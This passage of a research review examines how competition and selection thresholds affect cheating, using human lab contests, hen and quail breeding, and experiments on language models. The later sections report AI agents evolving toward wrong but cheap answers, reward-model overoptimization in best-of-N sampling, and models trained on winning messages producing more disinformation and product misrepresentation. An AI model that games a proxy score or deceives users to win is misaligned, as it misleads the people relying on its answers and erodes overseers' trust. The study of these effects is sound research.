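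Other experiments differ on which share of winners produces the most effort. Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues (2015), in *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last*, report that a 2004 experiment by Orrison, Schotter and Weigelt also found the highest effort with equal numbers of winners and losers. But in a 2003 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, effort kept rising with the number of winners. Effort in that contest had an upper limit, and the highest effort won, with luck playing no part.

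Dutcher and colleagues suspected that differences in pay had caused some of this disagreement, so they designed contracts with the same average pay and the same predicted effort. One contract gave only the best performer a higher prize, and another gave only the worst performer a lower one. In a made-up example with six workers, the first contract pays 150 to the best worker and 90 to each of the others, while the second pays 50 to the worst worker and 110 to each of the others. Both contracts have an average pay of 100 and a gap of 60 between prizes, but c is 5/6 under the first and 1/6 under the second.

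In this example, c changes while group size, average pay and the prize gap stay the same. Few other experiments isolate c so well. Because luck is symmetric, its density is the same at both thresholds, so standard theory predicts equal effort. But people worked harder to avoid being last than to be first. With a single winner, many participants chose very low effort, and their choices moved further from the most profitable ones over the rounds. With a single loser, almost nobody chose very low effort, though very high effort also became less common.

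A third contract had both a top prize and a bottom prize. No other contract produced more effort, and its advantage was clearest in groups of six. In groups of three, where each person is more likely to come last, the contract with only a bottom prize produced nearly as much effort. These results suggest that a high c does discourage people, and that a low c doesn't necessarily make them complacent. They don't show how c affects gaming, because participants could only choose how hard to work.

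Group size often changes along with c, the fraction of losers, because adding people to a contest with one winner raises c. Dutcher and colleagues report no clear trend with group size in the experiments by Orrison and colleagues and by Harbring and Irlenbusch. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* (List, Van Soest and colleagues, 2014) argues that the effect of adding competitors depends on how luck is distributed. An earlier version found that risk-averse participants worked less as groups grew.

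### Misreporting at medium competition

There are several theoretical reasons to expect the most gaming at an intermediate level of competition, and one experiment tested this directly. In *Cheating to win*, Cartwright and Menezes (2014) use a simple model of employees who can misreport their performance. In equilibrium, few employees misreport when competition is low or high, and most misreporting occurs at medium levels. Cartwright and Menezes tested this prediction with people and found good support for it.

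The model of a fixed-stake contest with a barrier to gaming produces a similar pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that people reason as the model assumes. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* says the mechanism behind the result is far from clear.

A model in the doctoral thesis *Doping in Sport* gives the opposite prediction for the most competitive case. In the model, athletes first decide how much to dope and then how hard to work, and the best performance always wins. Giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort if the organisers can monitor athletes, and the most cheating if they can't. Both predictions could be right in their own settings. Slightly exaggerating a sales report may help only somebody near the threshold, whereas an effective drug could move an athlete ahead of most competitors.

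The type of threshold may also matter. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, participants made words from anagrams for seven rounds and reported their own scores. Some earned a fixed amount per word, some competed in a tournament, and others received a bonus for reaching a target. The target led to significantly more false claims than either of the other schemes, but the number of correct words was about the same under all three. A target is an absolute threshold, so participants knew exactly how many words they were short, while those in a tournament had to guess how much lying would be enough. That difference could explain the result, and if so, people may cheat even in a competition with few losers.

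### Sabotage and the gap between prizes

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) later separated the size of the prize gap from total pay. They recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four, which stayed together for 30 rounds. In the main version, one member of each group acted as the employer and set the pay. The other three chose how much to work and how much to sabotage, and whoever had the highest output received the larger prize. One unit of sabotage cut each rival's output by one unit, so it improved the saboteur's relative position as much as a unit of work did, but it cost more.

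With the costs used in the experiment, the model predicts work equal to 7/24 of the prize gap and sabotage equal to 1/12 of it. If the gap is 120, each worker contributes 35 units of work and chooses 10 units of sabotage. Each worker's two rivals together destroy 20 units of that worker's output, so on average only 15 of the 35 units survive. Doubling the gap would double all these amounts, so the employer would still gain from a larger gap.

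Both work and sabotage rose with the prize gap. Raising total pay without changing the gap increased work but left sabotage unchanged, perhaps because extra work could both reward a generous employer and improve the worker's chance of winning. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage" instead of neutral labels. They also sabotaged less when the group could exchange messages, partly because employers and workers then agreed on more equal pay.

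Two of the three workers lost in every contest, so c was 2/3 throughout. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making more depend on winning, but not the effect of having more losers. In a competition with a fixed purse, more depends on winning when there are more losers.

Sabotage can also make honest work less worthwhile. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm in which participants could influence how their competitors' output was measured. Participants worked less because they expected unfair treatment from others, whereas contest theory usually models gaming as an addition to honest work.

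### Cheating with and without competition

A common experiment compares a contest with a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount for each unit produced. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007), in *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, asked students in Barcelona to solve computer mazes for 30 minutes and record their own scores. Students could cheat by pressing a forbidden button that solved a maze automatically, or by claiming mazes they hadn't solved. Software secretly recorded what they did.

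Participants earned 30 cents per maze under the piece rate. In the contest, only the best of six earned anything for the task, at €1.80 per maze. The sixfold rate kept average pay roughly comparable, but the reward for cheating changed along with the number of losers. The experiment had only one contest condition, in which five of six participants lost (c = 5/6), so it can't show whether a contest with a smaller fraction of losers would have had a different effect.

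Of the 65 students whose behaviour the software fully recorded, 37.5% cheated under the piece rate and 42.4% in the contest. This difference is not statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the data are also compatible with an increase of 25 percentage points. Competition did not increase the number of mazes people actually solved.

Participants who solved fewer mazes than the median cheated more under competition, while better players did not significantly change their behaviour. Women also cheated more under competition, but this was because they solved fewer mazes on average in this sample. One possible reason, consistent with contest theory, is that weak players have little chance of winning honestly and so have little to lose. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest another, that poor performers cheated to avoid embarrassment.

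Competition had a clearer effect in an Australian experiment. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, gave 119 participants sheets of 20 number grids and asked them to find two numbers in each grid that added up to 10. Only ten grids had a solution. Participants had five minutes, put their sheets in a box and reported their own scores. The researchers opened the box only after everyone had left and compared the sheets with the reports.

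Each participant earned 1 Australian dollar per reported grid under the piece rate. In the tournament, the researchers randomly paired participants and paid 2 dollars per grid to whoever reported more. Lying rose from 45% under the piece rate to 63% in the tournament, and participants solved fewer grids. Those who started with the tournament also lied more in the later piece-rate task, so a habit of lying formed under competition may continue after the competition ends.

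The tournament had a moderate c of 0.5 and roughly the same expected pay as the piece rate, but a lie could earn a participant much more in the tournament. Suppose a participant has solved four grids and the partner reports five. Claiming two extra grids earns an extra 2 dollars under the piece rate. In the tournament, the same claim raises the participant's payment from zero to 12 dollars. The increase in lying could therefore come from the larger financial gain, a desire to win, or both.

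### Money and the desire to win

In *Lying in competitive environments*, Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024) designed an online experiment to keep the financial gain from lying constant. Each participant privately saw a lottery result, either high or low, and then reported it. In the contest, the person with the higher report won the larger prize, and a random draw settled ties. Reporting "high" instead of "low" raised the chance of the larger prize by 50 percentage points, whatever the other person reported.

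The other versions offered the same financial gain without a contest. In one, a random draw replaced the opponent, so a lie harmed nobody else. In another, a passive bystander received the larger prize whenever the participant did not. In a later variation, the result also depended on someone's report from an earlier contest, so participants had to guess how honest that person had been.

| Version | Who loses from a lie | High reports |
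|---|---|---|
| Contest | A rival who can also lie | 57.4% |
| Individual choice | Nobody | 53.9% |
| Bystander | A person who cannot lie | 49.6% |
| Bystander, with an earlier contestant's report | A person who cannot lie | 52.6% |

The contest and the first bystander version had the same financial consequences for both people. The 7.8 percentage point difference between the two versions is statistically significant, and Dato and colleagues attribute it to a desire to win. They also asked people how socially acceptable lying was in each version. The answers were similar, so different social norms are unlikely to explain the result.

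A company deciding whether to introduce a contest would be more interested in how it compares with individual choice, but that difference was only 3.5 points and not statistically significant. Concern for the person who loses may partly offset the desire to win, although the measured effect of harming a bystander was not significant either. Dato and colleagues expect a stronger desire to win in contests of skill, since people can learn little about a person from how well they do in a lottery.

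Each contest in this experiment had two people and one winner, so the results can't show whether the desire to win grows with c. They do suggest that much of the extra lying in ordinary contests comes from the larger gains available. *Lying in Competitive Environments* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, cites another experiment in which lying increased with the gap between prizes.

In an experiment by the economist Marie Claire Villeval and co-authors, competition increased lying compared with a piece rate only if both players could cheat. People may lie partly because they expect to lose to a liar otherwise. If so, the organiser of a real competition would have a reason to prevent some cheating even if it couldn't prevent all of it.

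### Who chooses to compete

In most laboratory contests, the experimenter decides who competes, but Faravelli and colleagues added a final round in which participants chose between the piece rate and the tournament. About a third chose the tournament. The share was 40% among those who had lied in both earlier tasks and 24% among those who had never lied. None of the participants who said they expected others to be dishonest chose it.

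Dishonest people can therefore become more common in a competition before the organiser has removed anyone. This effect would add to the usual selection among competitors, and neither Braganza's simulation nor Smaldino and McElreath's includes it. It could also make cheating seem to be caused entirely by the rules when part of it comes from who applied.

Choosing to compete did not reduce output overall. People who chose the tournament solved an average of 4.4 grids, compared with 4.3 for those who chose the piece rate. A few honest participants entered voluntarily and averaged 5.0 grids, compared with 2.4 when the experimenters had made them compete. The group was very small, so this only hints that honest people respond differently to a contest they have chosen.

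### Forty-five experiments on the same question

Small differences in design can change the result of an experiment on competition. To measure how much, Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited independent research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). They ran 45 of the designs at the same time, randomly assigning about 400 of the 18,123 participants to each. Every design had one condition with competition and one without.

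On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the other condition about 52% of the time.

The effect varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.19, roughly twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, competition would improve moral behaviour in about three designs out of ten. With sampling error included, a single new experiment would likely produce an estimate between −0.48 and 0.31. Other researchers' ratings of the designs' quality did not explain the differences.

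About half the teams measured cheating or deception, while others measured donations or generosity. In one design, participants could win a bonus by claiming to have solved more puzzles than one other person. In another, 25 people competed at moving sliders, the best won £10, and everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. The fraction of losers was 0.5 in the first design and 0.96 in the second, but the designs also differed in almost every other way.

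Huber and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the kind of moral behaviour, on money prizes, or on whether immoral behaviour could help someone win. These features explained little of the variation. Huber and colleagues did not test the effect of the fraction of losers. Someone could classify the existing designs by c, but the designs differ in so many other ways that a new experiment that varied c within a single design would be more informative.

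Such an experiment might have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 2,200 people in each condition. If competition as a whole has an effect of that size, the difference between a moderate threshold and a harsh one could be even smaller. Designs that produce stronger effects would need fewer people, but researchers would have to check whether the result held in other settings.

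The average effect may be a poor guide to careers or businesses, because participants competed online against strangers for small prizes and none risked losing a livelihood. Dropout rates also differed between conditions in four designs, and adjusting for these differences reduced the average effect to −0.063.

### Taking risks when few can win

Contest theory predicts that taking risks improves a competitor's chances when fewer than half the competitors win, provided the available gamble is good enough. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, tested whether people would also take risks that reduced their chances of winning. They recruited 192 students in Norway to play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, everyone started with 100 units and could bet any number of them on a lottery with a 20% chance of success. Whoever finished the round with the most units won a cash prize.

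The best choice was to bet nothing. In a group of four, someone who bets less than everyone else wins whenever the other three lose their lotteries, which happens 51% of the time. Even if nobody bets, each person has a 25% chance of the prize in a random draw, which is better than the lottery's 20%.

| Contestants | Payout per unit bet | Told the winner's total | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
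| 2 | 4 | No | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 50.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | 52.1 | 18% |

The average bet doubled when Eriksen and Kvaløy increased the number of contestants from two to four. This also raised c, the fraction of losers, from 0.5 to 0.75, and they doubled the prize from 50 to 100 kroner to keep expected earnings the same. The larger group, the higher c or the larger prize could have made the contest feel more competitive.

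The higher lottery payout made no significant difference, which suggests that participants weren't simply trying to collect as many units as possible. Information about winners had a larger effect. When a winner finished with a high total, the others bet more in the next round. They seem to have learned from gamblers who got lucky, much as the simulated laboratories copy careless laboratories that got lucky.

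Replacing the losers with newcomers might have had the opposite effect. In a group of four where three people gamble and one bets nothing, the cautious player wins 51% of the time and each gambler wins about 16% on average. Newcomers who copied the actual winner's bet would therefore become more cautious, even while the existing players were learning to gamble more. The experiment could not show this because all the losers returned for the next round.

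## Selection experiments in which the competitors do not know the rule

People in a laboratory contest know how to win it, so their behaviour always includes some response to the incentive. Hens don't know that a breeder is counting their eggs, so if a flock changes over several generations, the reason is that some hens left more offspring than others. The same reasoning applies to language-model agents when nobody tells them what earns money, and to draft answers that a program scores before showing one to a user. Experiments on these competitors therefore come close to isolating the effect of selection.

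### Hens in shared cages

Egg producers usually keep several hens in a cage, where the hens peck one another, sometimes to death. Producers limit the damage by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. In 1982 William Muir of Purdue University started a breeding programme to find out whether selection could reduce the damage instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the method. Muir housed the daughters of one cock together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. A hen that laid well by driving the others from the feeder therefore gained no advantage in selection if her family's total egg production fell.

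| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived, out of a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. If only survival had improved, a hen would have laid about 181 eggs (348 days × 0.52 eggs a day). Muir also kept unselected hens one to a cage, where other hens couldn't peck them, and 9.1% of those died in a year. By the sixth generation, selected hens in group cages died no more often than these unselected hens did alone. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

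Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, compare these birds with a commercial line whose breeder had selected hens on their output in single-bird cages. The breeder caged the hens singly because nobody can tell which hen in a shared cage laid an egg. In the terms used for the laboratories, the proxy was a hen's egg output when caged alone, and the goal was her output when caged with others.

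The researchers put hens from three stocks into single cages and cages of twelve, with full light and untrimmed beaks. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most, followed by the group-selected hens and then the unselected hens. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in these cages had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 20% of the group-selected hens.

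The likelier explanation for the commercial hens' dangerousness is a correlated response, in which the genes that made a hen lay well alone also made her more dangerous to other hens. Pecking can't have raised their scores, since each breeding candidate had lived alone. Chance could also have contributed, because each selection method was represented by only one line of birds. The commercial line had also gone through many years of company breeding. Muir and colleagues report a gap of 20 years between the two samples of the stock, which is hard to reconcile with a programme that began in 1982 and was published in 1996, unless the first sample was older than the programme.

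In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behavior of the three stocks. In the cages of twelve, the group-selected hens were the least aggressive and the commercial hens the most. Young adults of all three stocks behaved alike in single cages, so a breeder who tested and inspected birds only there would have missed the difference in aggression.

Group selection changed how hens behaved in a shared cage, which was the only thing it had acted on, but it did not make the birds gentle in general. When Craig and Muir staged contests between pairs, group-selected hens were no milder than unselected hens, and group-selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and usually dominated them.

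### The popular version

Most people who have heard of this experiment know it from accounts that describe a different one. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that Muir kept nine hens to a cage and bred from the most productive hen in each, and that after several generations six of the nine were dead and the other three had plucked each other bare. Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order* describes Muir filling one cage with the most prolific hens from different cages and another with average ones. The management writer Margaret Heffernan used the story in a 2015 TED talk to argue against organisations that gather "superchickens", and more than two million people have watched the talk online. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* applies the story to the evaluation of scientists, on the grounds that the most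 productive hens in a coop are the ones that harm the others.

The retellings get the outcome roughly right. Wilson's figure of a 160% rise in egg production matches the rise from 91 to 237 eggs. But Wilson's introduction also describes a line bred from the best hen in each shared cage, which the 1996 abstracts do not mention. Muir compared his hens with an unselected control and with birds from a company that had scored its hens housed alone. In the interview that follows the introduction, Muir says that breeders could not measure individual hens in group cages, which would have made the experiment Wilson describes very hard to run.

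Muir's later descriptions may have added to the confusion. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write that Muir and Craig compared individual and group selection directly, starting from the same base population. Muir does object to one part of the popular version, because in his view the "super" hens were the ones that got along.

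The company scored hens in isolation, which removed any reward for bullying but also removed the breeder's only chance of noticing it. In the popular version, a bully wins by sabotaging her rivals, and the obvious remedy is to stop ranking cagemates against each other, which the company had already done. A university that judges each researcher purely on solo work would miss the same problem if productive researchers also tend to be bad colleagues. We can't tell from experiments on hens whether they do.

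### Changing the company and keeping the threshold

The quail experiment comes closer to the popular story, because the birds grew up in shared cages and the breeders selected individuals. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel put 16 quail in each cage with a fixed daily ration and selected for weight at 43 days. A bird that died before weighing counted as zero. They ran two lines with the same selection intensity and statistical method. In one line the 16 birds in a cage were half-siblings, and in the other no two had the same father.

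Weight rose by 1.30 g per breeding cycle in the family cages and by 0.13 g in the mixed ones, which was not significantly different from zero. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. In a family cage, a bird with genes for harming its neighbours tends to have neighbours with the same genes, so it weighs less and is less likely to breed.

The genetic estimates from the experiment explain why selection achieved so little in mixed cages. A quail's genes affect its own weight and the weight of each cagemate. The variance of the effect on its own weight is 24.6, and the covariance between the two effects is −1.2, so selection that raises a bird's own growth by 1 g also lowers each cagemate's weight by 1.2/24.6, or about 0.05 g. Each bird has 15 cagemates. Once all of them carry such genes, a quail gains 1 g from its own genes and loses 0.73 g to theirs, a net gain of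 0.27 g. If the estimates still held in larger cages, selection for a bird's own growth would make the population lighter in cages of 22 or more.

An earlier experiment on the same quail population, summarised in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, tried this kind of selection. One line was selected only for a bird's effect on its own weight. After 23 cycles it was no heavier, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. A second line, selected on an index that included effects on cagemates, gained 0.52 g per hatch. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes similar results in flour beetles and the small plant *Arabidopsis*, where selection worked on groups but not on individuals.

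None of these experiments varied the fraction of losers, but they show how much the results can depend on the score when the threshold is fixed. Progress was ten times as great in the family cages as in the mixed ones at the same selection intensity. An organiser unhappy with a competition's results might do better to change what the score covers than to move the cut-off.

### Language-model agents in a market

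Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on AI agents, with twenty agents and 25 rounds per run. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the user's question. In each round, they all got the same arithmetic problem, with two products of five-digit numbers. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them how they earned money, whether they had answered correctly, or that they could go bankrupt.

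Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free but every token of output (a word or part of one) cost 1 unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market and was replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was given no information about the market, reworded the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors for the replacement. A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the program replaced two random agents with reworded copies of other random agents. Each condition had ten runs.

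| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Agents replaced per round | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 6.7 | 32% |

The evolved prompts are in ordinary English and show the reason for the change. Prompts in the first market included instructions to work step by step and double-check. In the second, one prompt included "You are a silent calculator" and another "Silence is mandatory". No agent had decided to give customers bad answers to save money, but Claude gets multiplication right far more often when it writes out the working, which uses more tokens. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in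 the neutral condition, so the link existed before selection acted on it.

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore. The same tendency probably caused some of the improvement in the first market, though less than the neutral figure suggests, because that market replaced fewer than half as many agents. Selection in the token market brought accuracy 57 points below the neutral level, despite the upward drift from rewriting.

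Comparing the neutral and token conditions also helps separate the effect of selection from that of turnover. In Braganza's simulation, more losers meant more removals, so turnover alone could have caused the faster corruption. Here both conditions replaced about two agents a round, so the difference between 67% and 10% must come from which agents left and which ones the newcomers copied. This must also explain the loss of variety in the token condition, where every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. That never happened under neutral replacement.

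The payment rules determine where this absolute threshold lies. An agent breaks even in the first market if it answers 80% of problems correctly, and in the second if it uses 100 tokens. At the start, the average agent in each market lost a little over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. By the last round, the average agent in the first market earned 70 units a round, so most agents were safe. The average agent in the token market still lost 60 units a round, and bankruptcies continued.

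In an average round, about 4% of agents went bankrupt in the first market and 10% in the second, and every bankrupt agent was removed. Although these fractions of losers are very low, accuracy in the token market collapsed within 25 rounds. Newcomers copied only the top five, so the rule for copying was much stricter than the rule for removal.

Both markets are crude. Customers would pay full price for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten only if nobody checked them, as Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a market that prices accuracy and tokens together. The careful agents used 283 more tokens per answer than the terse ones and made 84 fewer errors per hundred answers, which suggests that they would come out ahead if the fine for an error were more than about 340 units. The fee would also have to rise, because at 100 units per answer an agent that writes 443 tokens goes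 bankrupt in its third round. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it would be.

Few experiments in this literature include a neutral condition, in which survival is random. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their work with an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the more successful half of a population of language-model agents survived each generation of a game about giving. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Because the experiment had no neutral condition, we can't tell how much of either change came from selection and how much from the way each model rewrites a strategy.

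### Best-of-N sampling

Selection can also operate on single answers, as in best-of-N sampling, where the user sees only the answer that a reward model scores highest. The score is a proxy for what the user would actually prefer. The share discarded is

c = 1 − 1/N

so N works as a dial for the fraction of losers. Two answers give c = 0.5, ten give 0.9 and a hundred give 0.99. The answers can't react to the rule, and the model that wrote them stays the same. Any change in what users see comes from selection.

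The usual measure of how far selection has moved the output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely an answer is with and without selection. To calculate it, rank everything the model might write by score, and let u be the fraction of it that a given answer beats. Without selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N has density N × u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection makes an answer at rank u more likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that win:

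distance = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/N among the winners. Since N = 1/(1 − c), the distance also equals −ln(1 − c) − c. The formula is exact if no two answers tie, and otherwise it is an upper limit.

| N | Fraction discarded, c | Distance | Selection intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
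| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Once N is large, each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 to the distance, but the intensity rises by less each time. Making the cut-off harsher therefore keeps moving the answers away from what the model would normally write, while improving the score by less and less.

The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for true preference and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then picked the best of N answers according to a small model and looked up what the large one thought of the winner. As N grew, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the distance, the gain in true score followed the curve

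gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that value, which is four times the distance. If the best N were 10, for example, the whole benefit would have disappeared by an N of about 740. In terms of c, the useful range would end somewhere between 0.9 and 0.999, and the peak would be easy to miss for anyone watching only the proxy.

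In this case, changing only the fraction of losers, and not the incentives, turns a useful competition into a harmful one. This can happen with heavy tails but not when the scores are jointly normal. The exact curve describes those reward models and may not fit newer ones. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N must have this problem when N is large and the reward model is wrong about certain answers. Their remedy also draws many answers, but it allows for errors in the score when accepting or rejecting them, and its guaranteed quality does not decline as N grows.

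### Training on the winners

Best-of-N has no heredity, because the next question goes to the same model. A developer can add heredity by training the model on the answers that won. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people who voted between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority preferred and discarded the other, so c was 0.5 throughout.

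After training, the old and new models competed against each other on fresh items. The new Llama model's share of the vote exceeded an even split by 6.3 percentage points in sales, 4.2 in elections and 2.8 on social media. For Qwen the figures were 0.1, 2.4 and 5.4. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harm.

| Share of messages with the harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
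|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In a typical example, a pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. That example comes from a second training method, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each pitch. Models trained this way usually won more votes. The method raised disinformation in Qwen's posts to 4.8% and lowered it in Llama's to 5.5%. It is a less pure case of selection because the model learns something about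 why a pitch won.

The abstract is slightly misleading about the trade-off. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain comes from the first method and the rise from the second. Under the first method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The election figures also combine results from different models, with a gain for Llama and harms for Qwen. The social media figures do come from the same model and method, and they are the worst of the three, with a gain of 7.5 percentage points and 189% more disinformation.

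Some of the changes rest on few messages. Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. It also came without any real gain in sales, so it can hardly be a side effect of selling better. El and Zou compare the trained models only with untrained ones and with each other. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would serve the same purpose as Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, showing how much of the change comes from training on the model's own output.

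The results also depend on who votes. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models gained at least as many votes on average. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but average disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Across both training methods, harm fell in seven of twenty comparisons with this audience, compared with two of twenty with the first.

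Selection for votes therefore spreads whatever tends to accompany a popular message, which for Llama's news posts was sometimes accuracy, so it does not increase every kind of dishonesty. The simulated votes seem reasonably realistic, at least for sales. Human readers preferred the pitches of a trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated audience. However, these readers chose between two descriptions and never received the product, and customers who discover that the silicone is missing may choose differently next time.

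### Wild evolution or domestication

Pilgrim and colleagues offer their experiment as evidence in a dispute that has so far relied mostly on abstract argument. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn that AI systems that can evolve could cause a major new transition in evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied the same year in *Domesticated, not feral* that such systems are not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller and colleagues answered that the danger is too serious to judge by intuition.

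Boudry's case builds on *The selfish machine?* (2025), which he wrote with Simon Friederich. They accept that AI systems vary, get copied and sometimes disappear, which is enough for evolution in the minimal sense. But they argue that people with foresight decide which systems to copy, as breeders do with animals, and can choose docile and obedient ones. In the wild, no one makes that choice, and selfish traits spread because they help their owners reproduce. On this view, a competitive market need not produce selfish machines as long as people control the copying.

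The hens fit that view poorly, because they were fully domesticated. A professional breeder chose every parent of the commercial line, and 89% of the birds still died when they had to live together, because the breeder controlled only what was measured. But once Muir selected on the right measure, he nearly eliminated the problem in a few generations, and wild populations have no one to do that for them. Domestication seems to protect animals mainly from harms that someone measures and cares about.

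Pilgrim and colleagues' markets fall between the two cases. People wrote the payment rule, but no person looked at an agent before the program copied it. A company that tries many prompts, keeps the profitable ones and never reads them is probably in a similar position. The result also weakens the case for looking for selfishness. The terse agents looked selfish because they took the fee and gave almost nothing useful in return, but they had no interests to pursue and did not know there was a fee.

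Breeders may also face competition. Muir says in the Prosocial World interview that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection and quickly got healthier, calmer animals. New owners later got rid of the group-selected lines because those pigs did worse than ordinary ones when farmers mixed the two.

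## Experiments with language models told that losers will be removed

Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell their agents the market's rules, so only selection could change behaviour. Other researchers explain the rules in the prompt and warn the model that losers will be removed. Any change in what the model writes then comes from the incentive, because its weights stay the same and, in most of these experiments, nobody copies the winners.

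The earliest example, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), both warns agents that losers will be removed and removes them. Twelve agents play a giving game, each starting with 10 units. In each round, a donor gives some units away and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents read in the prompt that they should maximise their own units and that the best-performing half will survive to the next generation. After twelve rounds, the program discards the other half and creates six new agents, which see the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

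This kind of threshold should discourage giving. A donor who gives up one unit gives a rival two, losing three units relative to that rival, and survival depends only on rank. Giving can still help the donor survive, because later donors see how a recipient has behaved and may reward generosity. Cooperation rose among the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, which developed elaborate ways of punishing free-riders, but it fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Since c was 0.5 for all three, the response depended heavily on the model. It also varied between runs of the same model, apparently depending on the strategies the first generation happened to write.

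### Debates with one winner

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of incentive. Four agents, each built on a different leading model, work on the same task for several rounds and see everything the others have written. In the ordinary version, they just discuss the task. In the competitive version, they are told in the prompt that the discussion is a zero-sum game with only one winner, that the losing agent "will be removed from the platform", and that completing the task comes first. No agent is actually removed in the basic competitive version.

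Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 4 on flattery, inflammatory tone, exaggerated claims about one's own work (puffery) and belittling of opponents, and the over-competition score is the average of the four. The three tasks were difficult search questions with a known answer, research proposals and short persuasive essays. For the last two, the researchers measured quality by checking factual claims against web searches.

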